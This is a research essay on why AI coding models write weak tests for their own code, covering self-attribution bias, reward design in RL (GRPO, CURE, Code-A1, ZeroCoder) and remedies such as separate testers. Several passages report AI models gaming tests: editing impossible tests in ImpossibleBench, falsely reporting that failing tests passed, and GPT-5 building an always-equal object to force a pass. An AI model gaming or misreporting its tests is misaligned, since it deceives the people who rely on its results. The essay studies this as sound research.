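Telling a model that it or another model had written the patch usually moved the average rating by no more than half a point out of 10. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. Both checks used insecure patches, which the models rated for harm, so the results may not apply exactly to ratings of correctness.

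GPT-5's score of 0.99 in a new conversation is evidence against shared misunderstanding in this sample. If GPT-5 had consistently misread the issues, it should also have misjudged its failing patches in the new conversation. Instead, it could nearly always tell which patches worked, and was less able to when the patches appeared in its own replies.

### Commitment, copying or a changed reading

*Self-Attribution Bias* compares its results to commitment bias, people's tendency to stand by a course of action because they chose it. This resembles motivated bias, since the model becomes more lenient towards work it has already produced. It also fits the finding that the effect on ratings is strongest when a model judges its own patches.

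The evidence from tests fits commitment less well. Konstantinou and colleagues found similar falls in both conditions, and Huang and colleagues found that models were misled less by their own code than by other code. Replacing correct code with incorrect code lowered the share of correct tests by an average of 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere and 8.5 points when the model had written it. Results varied widely around these averages, however. On HumanEval, StarCoder2-7B's share fell by 41 points with its own code and 18 with other code.

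Commitment might also affect ratings more than tests. A rating is an overall judgement, so a small bias can easily shift it, while a test requires a specific answer for a specific input. A model could overrate its pricing program and still write $90 as the price of 50 items in a test.

Another explanation is that models continue from whatever text is in front of them, and code specifies behavior more exactly than a description does. If so, anyone's code should influence the tests, as it did in the `equals` example. But this doesn't easily explain why GPT-5 became worse at rating its own patches while Claude Sonnet 4 didn't become worse at rating GPT-5's. Perhaps a model responds differently to text that it would have been likely to write, even if it can't identify the text as its own.

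Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, looked for the same influence in code that the models had not written. They showed four models Java code from open-source projects, sometimes with a bug added, and asked in a separate session for each test assertion whether it was correct. When shown the whole class, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of correct assertions if the code was correct but only 47% if it was buggy. The other three models also accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was buggy.

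This is what we would expect if the models were copying the code, but buggy code also made them reject more of the wrong assertions. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong assertions it rejected rose from 66% to 78%. The models may have become more willing to reject any assertion when the code looked wrong, so the result is weaker evidence that they were following the code.

The code might also change how the model reads the requirement, since existing code is often good evidence of what people want. A model that sees `> 50` beside "50 items or more" may conclude that the shop was speaking loosely and charges full price for 50. The fault would then cause a misreading that wasn't there when the model wrote the code.

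A researcher could separate copying from a changed reading by showing the model the code and then asking what the shop wants to charge for 50 items. If the model answers $90 but writes $100 in its test, it still reads the requirement correctly. If it answered $90 before seeing the code and answers $100 afterward, the code has changed its reading.

None of this rules out motivated bias. A model with a learned tendency to write passing tests could use the code to find out which answers will pass, and hiding the code would prevent that as well as copying. But such a model could more easily get a pass by leaving out the inputs that trigger the fault, and the models that saw the faulty code often triggered the fault at least as frequently as those that didn't.

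The effect also appears without reinforcement learning. StarCoder2-7B was trained only to predict text, so it was never rewarded for passing tests. In Huang and colleagues' HumanEval results, 74.5% of its tests were right when it saw the description with correct code, and 40.8% when the code was incorrect.

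## What training by reward adds to either cause

Bad tests don't require reinforcement learning, but RL can make them more common, and the kind of bad test it favours depends on where the reward comes from. For a model that writes both a program and its tests, there are three possible sources:

- **Held-out tests.** *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the standard form, in which code earns 1 if it passes every test in a trusted suite and 0 otherwise.
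- **Self-written tests.** The code earns 1 if it passes the tests that the model itself wrote.
- **A judge who reads the model's report.** A person or another model reads the claim that the tests pass and scores it without running anything.

### Four attempts at the discount

Many developers train coding models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward *R* with the rest of the group:

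advantage = (*R* − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes everything in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the requirement "orders of 50 items or more get 10% off", with items at $2 each. Each attempt contains a program and some tests, and the held-out tests include an order of 50.

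| Attempt | Reward from own tests | Advantage | Reward from held-out tests | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code, correct tests | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Wrong code, test at 50 expects $90 | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong code, test at 50 expects $100 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong code, no test at 50 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

With rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 1, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43. When the reward comes from the model's own tests, training discourages only the attempt whose test caught the fault. It encourages the misreading as strongly as the correct answer, in both the code and the test. This calculation doesn't depend on any wish for the code to pass, so reward can entrench a misreading without one.

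Training on these rewards still helps somewhat. If the four kinds of attempt were equally common and training eliminated the discouraged one, the share of correct programs would rise from a quarter to a third. But the model's tests, which caught one wrong program in three before training, would catch none afterwards.

When a model understands the requirement, the same reward also trains it to leave out inputs that could expose errors in its code. Suppose its code handles 50 items correctly 80% of the time. Including a correct test at 50 gives an average reward of 0.8, and skipping it gives 1. A model that misreads the requirement loses no reward by testing 50, because its code and its expected output agree.

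If the model writes code and tests in separate sessions, training by reward tends to reinforce the more common reading of the requirement. Suppose the model takes "50 or more" to mean "more than 50" in 60% of sessions. Code with that misreading then passes 60% of randomly chosen tests that check the value 50, while correct code passes 40%, so training reinforces the misreading. If the misreading occurred in only 40% of sessions, training would reinforce the correct reading.

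With held-out tests, the three wrong programs earn the same reward whatever tests the model wrote for them, unless the model can run its own tests and repair the code before submitting it. If it could, it would find and fix the fault in the attempt whose test expected $90. The rewards would become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1. Held-out tests would then indirectly reward a good self-written test.

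This depends on the held-out tests being good. If whoever wrote them had also misread the discount and expected $100 for 50 items, only the correct program would fail.

A judge who reads reports would give the same rewards as self-written tests if the reports were honest, but this arrangement rewards false reports as well as weak tests. Suppose a fifth attempt has the same failing test as the second but reports that everything passed. It earns a reward of 1. The four attempts that report success each get an advantage of +0.5, and the second attempt, which honestly reports its failure, gets −2.

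There seems to be little direct research on rewards of that kind, but running tests is slow, which gives developers a reason to score them without running them. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a program and a new test and predict whether the tests would run successfully, cover more of the code and catch more faults inserted on purpose. The model averaged 0.69 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. They propose using its predictions as a reward in RL. Their label for a correct test depends on whether it runs successfully on the existing code, so a test that expects $100 from the faulty pricing program would count as correct, and one that expects $90 would not.

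### Training on self-written tests

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded three small Qwen models only when their code passed every model-written test. The tests themselves earned no reward. In the offline version, the model wrote the tests once, before training, and in the online version it wrote new ones during training.

The largest of the three models, with 7B parameters, averaged 34.7% across six sets of coding problems before training, 31.1% after offline training and 32.9% after online training. The other two models' averages also fell after both kinds of training, in one case by only 0.1 points. Much of the 7B model's decline came from a set of 60 competition problems. It solved 11 of them before training and 3 or 5 afterwards, depending on the kind of training. It improved on some other sets, so the results are fairly weak evidence that the reward does harm, though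 it clearly didn't help much.

Fan and colleagues suggest the tests were too weak to tell correct programs from plausible faulty ones. The model wrote its tests without seeing the code, and nothing rewarded it for making them lenient. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if one reward covered both the code and the tests, as in the discount example.

ZeroCoder trains the model to write better tests as well as better code. It runs every program against every test and uses the pattern of passes to pick a group of programs that are probably correct. Programs in the group get a reward of 1. A test gets 1 if a program from the group passes it, and up to 1.5 more for failing *mutants*, which are copies of that program with small changes. Without the mutants, a test could get full reward by asserting something that is always true.

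This training raised the 7B model's average to as much as 39.8%. A version that also used ten problems with known answers reached 42.2%, but without the reward for catching mutants it reached only 35.3%. So rewarding tests only for agreeing with probably correct programs barely changed the model's coding performance.

Mutants don't solve the problem of a shared misreading. If most of the programs contain `> 50`, the group judged probably correct may contain it too. One mutant might change `>` to `>=`, which makes the program correct. A test that wrongly expects $100 for 50 items then gets credit both for agreeing with the chosen program and for failing on the mutant, while a test that correctly expects $90 gets no credit for either.

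Fan and colleagues measured how often the chosen programs failed the official tests. This error rate fluctuated during training and sometimes rose with fixed rules for choosing the group. Adjusting the rule at each step with the ten known problems kept the rate lower. A few trusted answers can help keep agreement in line with correctness, although they can't reveal a misreading that appears only on other problems.

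### How CURE scores a test

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, describe CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, using only the problem's description. CURE then runs each program on trusted tests, gives it a point for each test it passes, and treats it as correct if it passes them all.

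The reward for a model-written test comes from asking when such tests can identify the better of two programs. Suppose one program is correct, the other is incorrect, and the one that passes more tests wins. Wang and colleagues define

*μ* = *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁) − (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀,

where:

- *p*ᵤ is the chance that a model-written test is correct.
- *p*₀₁ is the chance that an incorrect program passes a correct test. It is high when the tests lack revealing inputs.
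- *p*₀₀ is the chance that an incorrect program passes an incorrect test. It is high when the tests repeat the program's mistakes.

The first term is the chance that a test is correct and catches the faulty program, and the second is the chance that a test is wrong and approves the faulty program. Each test of the first kind adds one point to the correct program's lead over the faulty one, and each test of the second kind subtracts one, so *μ* is the correct program's average lead per test.

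As the number of tests grows, the correct program becomes almost certain to win if *μ* is positive, and the incorrect program does if *μ* is negative. When *μ* is positive, the correct program's chance of winning with *N* tests is at least 1 − exp(−*μ*²*N*/8). For example, if 60% of tests are correct, *p*₀₁ is 0.5 and *p*₀₀ is 0.1, then *μ* is 0.26 and more tests help. If the model usually misreads the problem, so that only 30% of tests are correct and *p*₀₀ is 0.9, then *μ* is −0.48 and more tests do harm.

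Wang and colleagues say that incorrect tests rarely favour incorrect programs in practice, but can do so when the problem is ambiguous, few of the tests are correct, or only two outputs are possible. A shared misreading is most likely in the first case.

CURE estimates *μ* separately for each test. A test that every correct program passes earns a point for each incorrect program that fails it. A test that any correct program fails loses a point for each incorrect program that passes it. (This follows the paper's description in words. The printed formula multiplies over all the programs, which would cancel the positive reward whenever one of them was incorrect.)

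A simpler rule would give a test a score of 1 if every correct program passes it and 0 otherwise. The table compares the two rules on one correct pricing program and three that contain `> 50`.

| Test | CURE's reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items, expects $90 | +3 | 1 |
| 10 items, expects $20 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 items, expects $95 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 items, expects $100 | −3 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues reject the simpler rule because it encourages trivial tests. It gives the same reward for testing 10 items as for testing 50. It also treats a test that expects $95 as being as bad as one that expects $100, although only the second would help a faulty program outscore a correct one.

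On a model with 14 billion parameters, the simpler rule left *p*₀₁ at 42.2% and *p*₀₀ at 14.7%, while CURE's rule brought these failure rates down to 36.5% and 9.1%. The proportional drop was larger for *p*₀₀, the rate at which wrong programs pass wrong tests. Across the 7B and 14B models, the share of correct tests rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3.

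CURE needs trusted tests, though not a known correct program. If the trusted tests left out the 50-item case, all four pricing programs would count as correct and every test in the table would earn 0. Once a model has learned from trusted tests, its own tests can be good enough to train on. Wang and colleagues trained a 14B model using tests from a CURE-trained 4B model as the only source of reward, and the 14B model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests.

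### Setting two models against each other

CURE's tester never sees the programs it will test. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, wanted to show the tester the code so that it could target a particular program's weaknesses. They argue that this isn't safe when one model writes both the code and the tests, because the model would write trivial tests and collect an easy reward for passing them. They call this self-collusion.

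Code-A1 therefore trains two models with opposing rewards. The coder's reward is the share of tests that its program passes. Half of the tester's reward is the share of its tests that are valid, and the other half grows with the share that the program fails. Code-A1 also saves tests that earlier programs failed and runs new programs on them, so the coder loses reward if an old bug returns.

Collusion could arise if a single model received both the coder's and the tester's rewards. If a program passes a share *p* of valid tests and there are no earlier failures on record, the coder earns *p* and the tester earns 0.5 + 0.5(1 − *p*). The total is 1 + 0.5*p*, which is highest when the code passes every test. But Code-A1 compares a set of tests only with other sets written for the same program. If a single model were trained that way, harder tests would still earn more than easier ones, and collusion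 would have to arise in some other way.

Wang and colleagues don't measure collusion. They cite Denison and colleagues' 2024 study of reward tampering, but that means a model interfering with the process that sets its reward, which is different from writing trivial tests. Collusion could not have occurred in their own single-model comparison, because they hid the code from the tester to prevent it. The table shows average coding scores for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and scored 51.21% before training.

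| | Tester can't see the code | Tester sees the code |
|---|---|---|
| One model does both jobs | 55.88% | Not tested |
| Two models | 55.00% | 56.95% |

Two models did slightly worse than one when the code was hidden. The gain came from showing the tester the code, but the experiment didn't include a single model that could see its code while writing tests, so the results don't show whether the gain requires two models. The tester's prompt may also matter, because it always calls the program "Buggy Code" and asks for inputs on which the program departs from the question, much as Myers and colleagues advise testers to try to find errors. A single model might test its own code well with the same prompt.

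Seeing the code can help the tester in Code-A1, even though Konstantinou and colleagues found that models write worse tests after seeing a faulty program. Code-A1 has a known correct program for every training problem. It runs each test's input through that program and replaces the tester's expected output if it is wrong. The tester can therefore use the code to choose inputs likely to expose bugs, and any wrong answer it copies from the code is corrected before it reaches the coder.

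Suppose the tester writes five tests for the faulty pricing program, and one of them expects $100 for 50 items. The known program returns $90, so Code-A1 changes the expected price to $90, and the faulty program fails the corrected test. The table shows the tester's reward for this and two alternatives, assuming the other four tests are valid and the faulty program passes them.

| Test at 50 items | Share valid | Share the program fails | Tester's reward |
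|---|---|---|---|
| Expects $90 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expects $100, corrected to $90 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| None (five other tests) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Opposing rewards alone would not correct the misreading. If both models took "50 or more" to mean "more than 50" and there was no known solution, the faulty program would pass the $100 test. A correct program would fail it, and the tester would earn a reward for that failure. The tester could even write a test that expects a price of $0, which every program would fail.

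Wang and colleagues also tried having the tester supply only inputs, while the known program supplied the expected outputs. The coder's average barely changed, falling from 56.95% to 56.59%, so its training depended little on the tester giving the right answers. But when the tester later worked alone, only about 11% of its tests were valid, compared with 16% for the untrained model. Even with the full method, only about 37% of the 7B tester's tests were valid on a separate benchmark, which would be a serious problem without a known solution to correct them.

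Code-A1's coders did slightly better than coders trained on human-written tests at all three sizes, by 0.72, 1.01 and 0.35 percentage points. In one example, a program had to find all the distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The program passed all eight human-written tests but could list the same set twice. The trained tester caught this with lists of repeated numbers, such as −2 followed by four 1s. The example shows how a tester that sees the code can find inputs that people missed.

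### Does a trained model want its code to pass?

A model can show motivated bias without wanting anything, but it should behave differently if something like a wish lies behind the bias. A habit of skipping boundary tests should appear mostly in situations like those in training. A model that wants its code to pass should also look for new ways to pass when the familiar ones stop working.

One view is that some models have a functional equivalent of a wish, an internal state that pushes them towards passing and subsides when they succeed. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Three models wrote short stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. None of the stories mentioned cheating. The researchers subtracted the models' average internal activations for the "going well" stories from those for the "going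 badly" stories, and called the resulting direction *task badness*.

They then measured task badness while the models worked on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict one another. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations during the ten turns before the model first edited a test, but by only 0.2 points in runs without cheating. After the cheating it fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks, while it stayed at 5.6% in runs where the model kept failing honestly.

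Changing the activations also changed the behaviour. On a task where Qwen normally cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness cut the rate to 39%, while subtracting a random direction made no difference. On another task, adding task badness raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Qwen recognised that the tests were impossible in both cases, so the change in cheating didn't come from a change in whether it understood the problem. With less task badness, it kept trying honest fixes for longer.

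Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe a state that builds up as tests fail, makes cheating more likely and fades after the tests pass. In those ways it acts like a wish. They call it pressure and compare it with the pressure on people who cheat when they are falling short of a goal. They also suggest that RL could strengthen the link between pressure and cheating if cheating relieves the pressure and earns a reward, but they didn't train models to test this.

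Task badness might instead measure how badly the work is going. When the researchers subtracted twice as much of it, Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. So the direction contains information about failure as well as whatever makes the model cheat. The fall in task badness after cheating is ambiguous too, because Qwen often justified editing a test by saying that the test contained a typo, and it may have concluded that the work was finished.

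Researchers studying Qwen split task badness into a part that resembles emotions such as desperation and shame, and a remainder more related to the state of the task. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder cut it only to 70%. This counts against the idea that task badness affects cheating only as a gauge of how the task is going. However, their changes to the model's activations were about ten times larger than the natural rise before cheating, so the natural state probably explains only part of the cheating.

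The results from the other models fit less well with an explanation based on wanting the code to pass. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating, but task badness was about as high before honest failures as before cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting it had no effect on a task whose instructions didn't make clear whether copying a competitor's work was allowed. The models were working with tests that other people had written, so these results don't show whether the same state affects how a model tests its own code.

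The opposing view is that training selects whatever behaviour earns reward, so the result can be explained without assuming that the model wants the code to pass. The CURE paper explains trivial tests purely by what the reward encourages. In Code-A1, when the tester was rewarded only for valid tests, and not for exposing faults, it settled on trivial ones because they are an easy way to be valid. That tester was a separate model and gained nothing when the code passed, so it had no reason to want the code to pass.

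Selection explains where a behaviour came from, but it doesn't rule out that the model wants to pass. Natural selection shaped human desires, and people still have them. The better argument for the selection view is that it explains weak tests with fewer assumptions. It doesn't explain as easily why GPT-5 would create an object that counts as equal to any string, which looks like a search for some way to pass. But a model trained on many kinds of task may have learned many tricks, and it could find one that works without wanting to pass.

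A third position is that behaviour can't settle the question, because a model that wants a pass and a model with a habit of skipping boundaries can write the same tests. Only evidence from inside the model could then settle it. *Breaking Bad* shows that researchers can get such evidence, but also that it depends on how they build their measure. Task badness was almost unrelated to two directions that other researchers had built for similar purposes, perhaps because the methods differed.

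Selection is enough to explain the weak self-written tests researchers have seen so far. The evidence for a wish-like state comes mainly from one model gaming other people's tests. A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model, one rewarded for passing its own tests and the other for passing held-out tests, and then have both test a program containing `> 50`. Researchers could measure task badness, an internal state, as each copy chose its inputs, then subtract it and see whether a missing test at 50 appeared. If it did, and the model gave $90 as the right price throughout, that state would be helping to keep the test out. If the test stayed missing, a habit would be the more likely explanation, though the researchers might have measured the wrong state.

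## Which remedy works against which cause

Tests may lack inputs that would reveal bugs, or they may have wrong expected outputs. Most remedies fix one of these problems much better than the other, so the choice of remedy depends more on which problem the tests have than on whether the model has anything like a wish.

The detection formula, *r* × (1 − *s*), shows how large the difference can be. Take the misreader, with a 0.8 chance of including a revealing input (*r*) and a 0.7 chance of repeating the program's error in the expected output (*s*), and the motivated author, with *r* = 0.35 and *s* = 0.3. Suppose that paying for faults found raises *r* to 0.9, and that clarifying the requirement lowers *s* to 0.1. The share of faults caught would be:

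| Author | No remedy | Pay for faults | Clarify the requirement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreader | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Motivated author | 0.245 | 0.63 | 0.315 | 0.81 |

Paying the misreader catches only three more faults per hundred, and clarifying the requirement for the motivated author catches only seven more. Copying from the code also raises *s*, but clarification may not help much there, since in Konstantinou and colleagues' study a correct description barely helped the models that were given faulty code.

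Here is what each remedy should do to each cause, judging by how it works:

| Remedy | Motivated bias | Shared misunderstanding | Copying from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for faults found | Strong effect | Little effect | Should help, since a copied output never fails |
| Separate tester | Helps if the tester gains nothing from a pass | Helps only if the tester reads the requirement correctly | Helps only if the tester can't see the code |
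| Fresh context | May leave a learned habit in place | Corrects a lapse but not a habitual misreading | Prevents it if the code is hidden |
| Different model | Helps if the habit is peculiar to the first model | Helps if the two models misread differently | Little effect unless the code is hidden |
| Clarifying questions | Little effect | Strong effect if the author asks the right question | Little effect while the code is visible |
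| Examples agreed with the requester | Supply inputs that the author avoided | Correct the outputs for those inputs | Correct the outputs for those inputs |
| General properties | Take the choice of inputs away from the author | Help if the misreading breaks the property | Help if the property doesn't come from the code |

### Showing a tester the faults it missed

During training, opposed rewards like Code-A1's push a tester to look for faults. After training, a user can do something similar by showing the model which faults its tests missed. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for Python modules, then ran the tests on slightly altered copies of the code (mutants). The same model, acting as a critic, then received the mutants the tests had missed and wrote new tests to catch them, for up to four rounds.

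In the better controlled of two experiments, the model wrote five starting suites for each of four modules. The critic's tests caught an average of 78% of the mutants that the starting suites had missed (95% confidence interval 59% to 94%). The model could evidently find many revealing inputs once it knew where to look. We can't infer from this why it left them out at first, since haste would produce the same result as wanting the code to pass.

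Mutants have the same weakness here as in ZeroCoder's training because the method treats the existing code as correct. If the pricing program contains `> 50`, the only test that catches the `>= 50` mutant expects full price for 50 items. The method finds the missing input but pairs it with the wrong price. The input is still useful if someone then asks the shop what 50 items should cost.

Rewarding testers for failures can also produce tests that reject correct code. Suppose a tester catches 72% of faulty programs but also fails 20% of correct ones. If 80 of 100 programs are correct, the tester raises about 14 true alarms and 16 false ones. A programmer who trusts every alarm would damage more programs than the tests helped to fix. Rewarding only confirmed faults removes the incentive to write such tests, but a trusted program or person has to confirm them.

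### Hiding the code from the tester

A separate tester has less reason to want the code to pass, but could still adopt the author's misreading of the requirement. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that this can happen when the tester reads the author's code, explanation or tests. The paper leaves open whether separate contexts are enough or whether the tester should be a different model.

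A fresh context helps test writing more than code review. It raised fault detection from about 14% to 25% in Konstantinou and colleagues' study, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found almost no benefit for reviews. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by a Claude model, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Reviews by the same model had an F1 score of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

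The likely reason is that a reviewer has to read the code, whereas a tester in a fresh context can work from the requirement alone. Song's new session removed the conversation but left the faulty work in view. The studies also differ in other ways. For example, Song's reviewer could no longer see the original request in the new session. But anyone who uses a fresh context to prevent copying should still keep the code out of it.

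Tests that a model writes without seeing the code can still be wrong in ways that favour its own programs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran each suite on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs for the same request.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Wrong programs that the suites failed |
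|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

A useful suite should fail wrong programs more often than correct ones. Fable's suites seem to have done the opposite, since 44% of them didn't pass the correct program. We'd expect this if Fable read parts of the specification the same way when writing tests and programs, but the human programmer read them differently. The evidence is weak, though. The figure for wrong programs comes from only seven projects and has an interval of 1% to 29%. About a tenth of Fable's suites didn't run, which may account for some of the 44%. A specification can also leave details open, so that a reasonable test conflicts with a reasonable program.

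The false alarms are a problem whatever their cause. With any of these four models, self-written suites often fail correct code, so a programmer who changed the code after every failure would often change code that was already correct.

### Using a different model

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports one of the largest gains from a separate tester. It covers finite element analysis, which simulates physical structures on a computer. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code or Astra's conversation. Astra then used the test results to correct its code. The pair scored 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable in a single pass.

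This set-up combines a separate tester, hidden code, a different model and repeated chances to fix the program. Any of these could have produced much of the gain. A fairer test of whether using a different model helps would have Astra write tests for Astra's code under the same conditions, including the same number of corrections.

Song's experiment comes closer to isolating the difference between models. A review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two new-session reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from combining two different ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

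There are other reasons to be cautious about this experiment. Song is the sole author, the work hasn't been peer reviewed, and the raw outputs of the Claude reviews don't survive. He excluded one set of Claude reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, so he couldn't confirm that a model had written them.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares models judging their own solutions, solutions from other models in their family, and solutions from other families. Judging across families was often more useful, because models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning. As models became stronger, they became worse at checking their own solutions and better at checking those from other families. These findings may not fully apply to writing tests, since the study only covers judging solutions.

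Other evidence suggests that stronger models from different developers increasingly make the same mistakes. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that tested more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, chance alone would give 33%. The overlap was greater among larger and more accurate models. A second model can therefore be a good judge overall and still misread a requirement in the same way as the first.

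Otterson's comparison shows how easily researchers can get this question wrong. An early analysis found an advantage for a critic from a different provider, with a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵, but nearly all of that advantage came from a limit on output length that silently cut off the more verbose model. In the later experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 18 percentage points more of the missed mutants than Claude, at less than a fifth of the cost. However, one of the 20 runs accounted for much of that difference, and some of the rest came from technical failures in one of the two set-ups.

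### Conventions that every reviewer missed

A different model doesn't help when all the models lack the same information. Zietsman (2026) tested this in three small experiments. In each experiment, he planted one bug in each of five Python functions and asked models to review the code without a specification. He also wrote executable examples in advance, each giving a situation and the result it should produce, so that a program could check them automatically.

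The bugs in the first experiment were textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in dividing a list into pages. Claude found all five bugs in each of five runs, so the examples added nothing.

In the second experiment, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. At first, comments in the code stated those conventions, which gave the reviewer a specification to compare against. Zietsman then replaced the comments with neutral descriptions and reran the experiment. Claude found three of the bugs in every run and a fourth in four of five. In all five runs, it missed that a function for estimating interest rates used a straight line where the bond market uses a logarithmic method, and instead raised a concern about whether the data were sorted.

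The third experiment used four reviewers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini, and Amazon Q. Each reviewed every function five times. The numbers of runs in which they found the bug were:

| Convention | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
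| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The reviewers found the bug in 57 of 100 runs, while the examples exposed all five bugs. No reviewer, in any of its five runs, caught the violation of the medical rule that codes for external causes of injury can't be the main diagnosis. The reserve fuel code swapped the rules for jet and piston aircraft. Claude stated the swapped rules as correct in all five runs, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. Using a reviewer from a different model family therefore helped with reserve fuel but not with the diagnosis codes.

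Zietsman acknowledges several limits. Most importantly, he knew where the bugs were and aimed the examples at them, whereas examples written for a real project would miss many faults. He also chose the functions to test his hypothesis, and he describes the results as directional and not statistically significant. The four reviewers came from only three model families, because Amazon Q runs on a Claude model.

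The experiment shows that adding reviewers is a poor substitute for finding out the conventions. It doesn't show that examples work better than stating the conventions in a plain sentence, because the examples contained them and the reviewers' instructions did not. Zietsman also notes that if a specification is wrong, the automatic checks will confirm the wrong behaviour.

### Asking what the request means

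The most direct way to learn the rule is to ask, but models often don't. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took programming problems from LiveCodeBench and deleted one to three details from each, producing 419 incomplete tasks. A model could ask one question or submit its code. If the question matched a deleted detail, the model received the answer and could ask again, for up to six rounds. Otherwise, it was told that the point was not ambiguous.

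The tasks needed about 1.6 questions each. GPT-5 asked an average of 0.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.2, but many of its questions missed the deleted details. When two details were missing, no model asked about both on more than 8% of tasks. Six models, one of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, gave these results:

| Model | Correct with complete requirement | Correct after a chance to ask |
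|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 52.5% | 41.1% |

Extended reasoning made Claude slightly better on complete requirements and worse on incomplete ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that more reasoning helps a model work out an interpretation it has already chosen, but doesn't lead it to check whether that interpretation is right. When the researchers gave the models all the missing answers without waiting for questions, they performed almost as well as with complete requirements, so the models could use the answers but weren't asking for them.

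Asking questions has limited use against shared misunderstanding, because an author asks only after noticing that a request has more than one reading, and a confident misreader sees only one. In one example, Fang and colleagues deleted a sentence saying that a stack of cards would never be empty, but the task description still mentioned the 100 cards it started with. The model's program started with an empty stack. The model had enough information but misread it, so nothing prompted it to ask a question.

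Newer models haven't clearly solved this. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that asks only about details likely to change what the program does. On incomplete tasks, it raised the share of correct programs from 56.1% to 57.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 62.5% to 64.6% for GPT-5.5. Another questioning method, ClarifyGPT, lowered Gemini's score to 53.4%. Questions also interrupt the user, so gains this small may not justify asking many.

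The potential gain can be much larger. In *ClarEval* (2026), GPT-4o solved 8.9% of tasks from vague instructions and 89.0% after an ideal answerer had resolved the ambiguities. That is an upper limit for tasks that researchers had deliberately made vague, because it assumes that someone identifies every missing detail and answers correctly. The models in Fang and colleagues' study had to find the details themselves.

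### Agreeing on examples

A system can look for possible misreadings without relying on the author to notice them. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, has a model write several programs and several tests, then runs every test on every program. It shows the user a test on which the programs disagree and asks whether the test is right. It ranks the tests by

score = programs in the smaller group / programs in the larger group,

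where the two groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it. A score near 1 means that the answer will eliminate about half of the programs whatever the user says.

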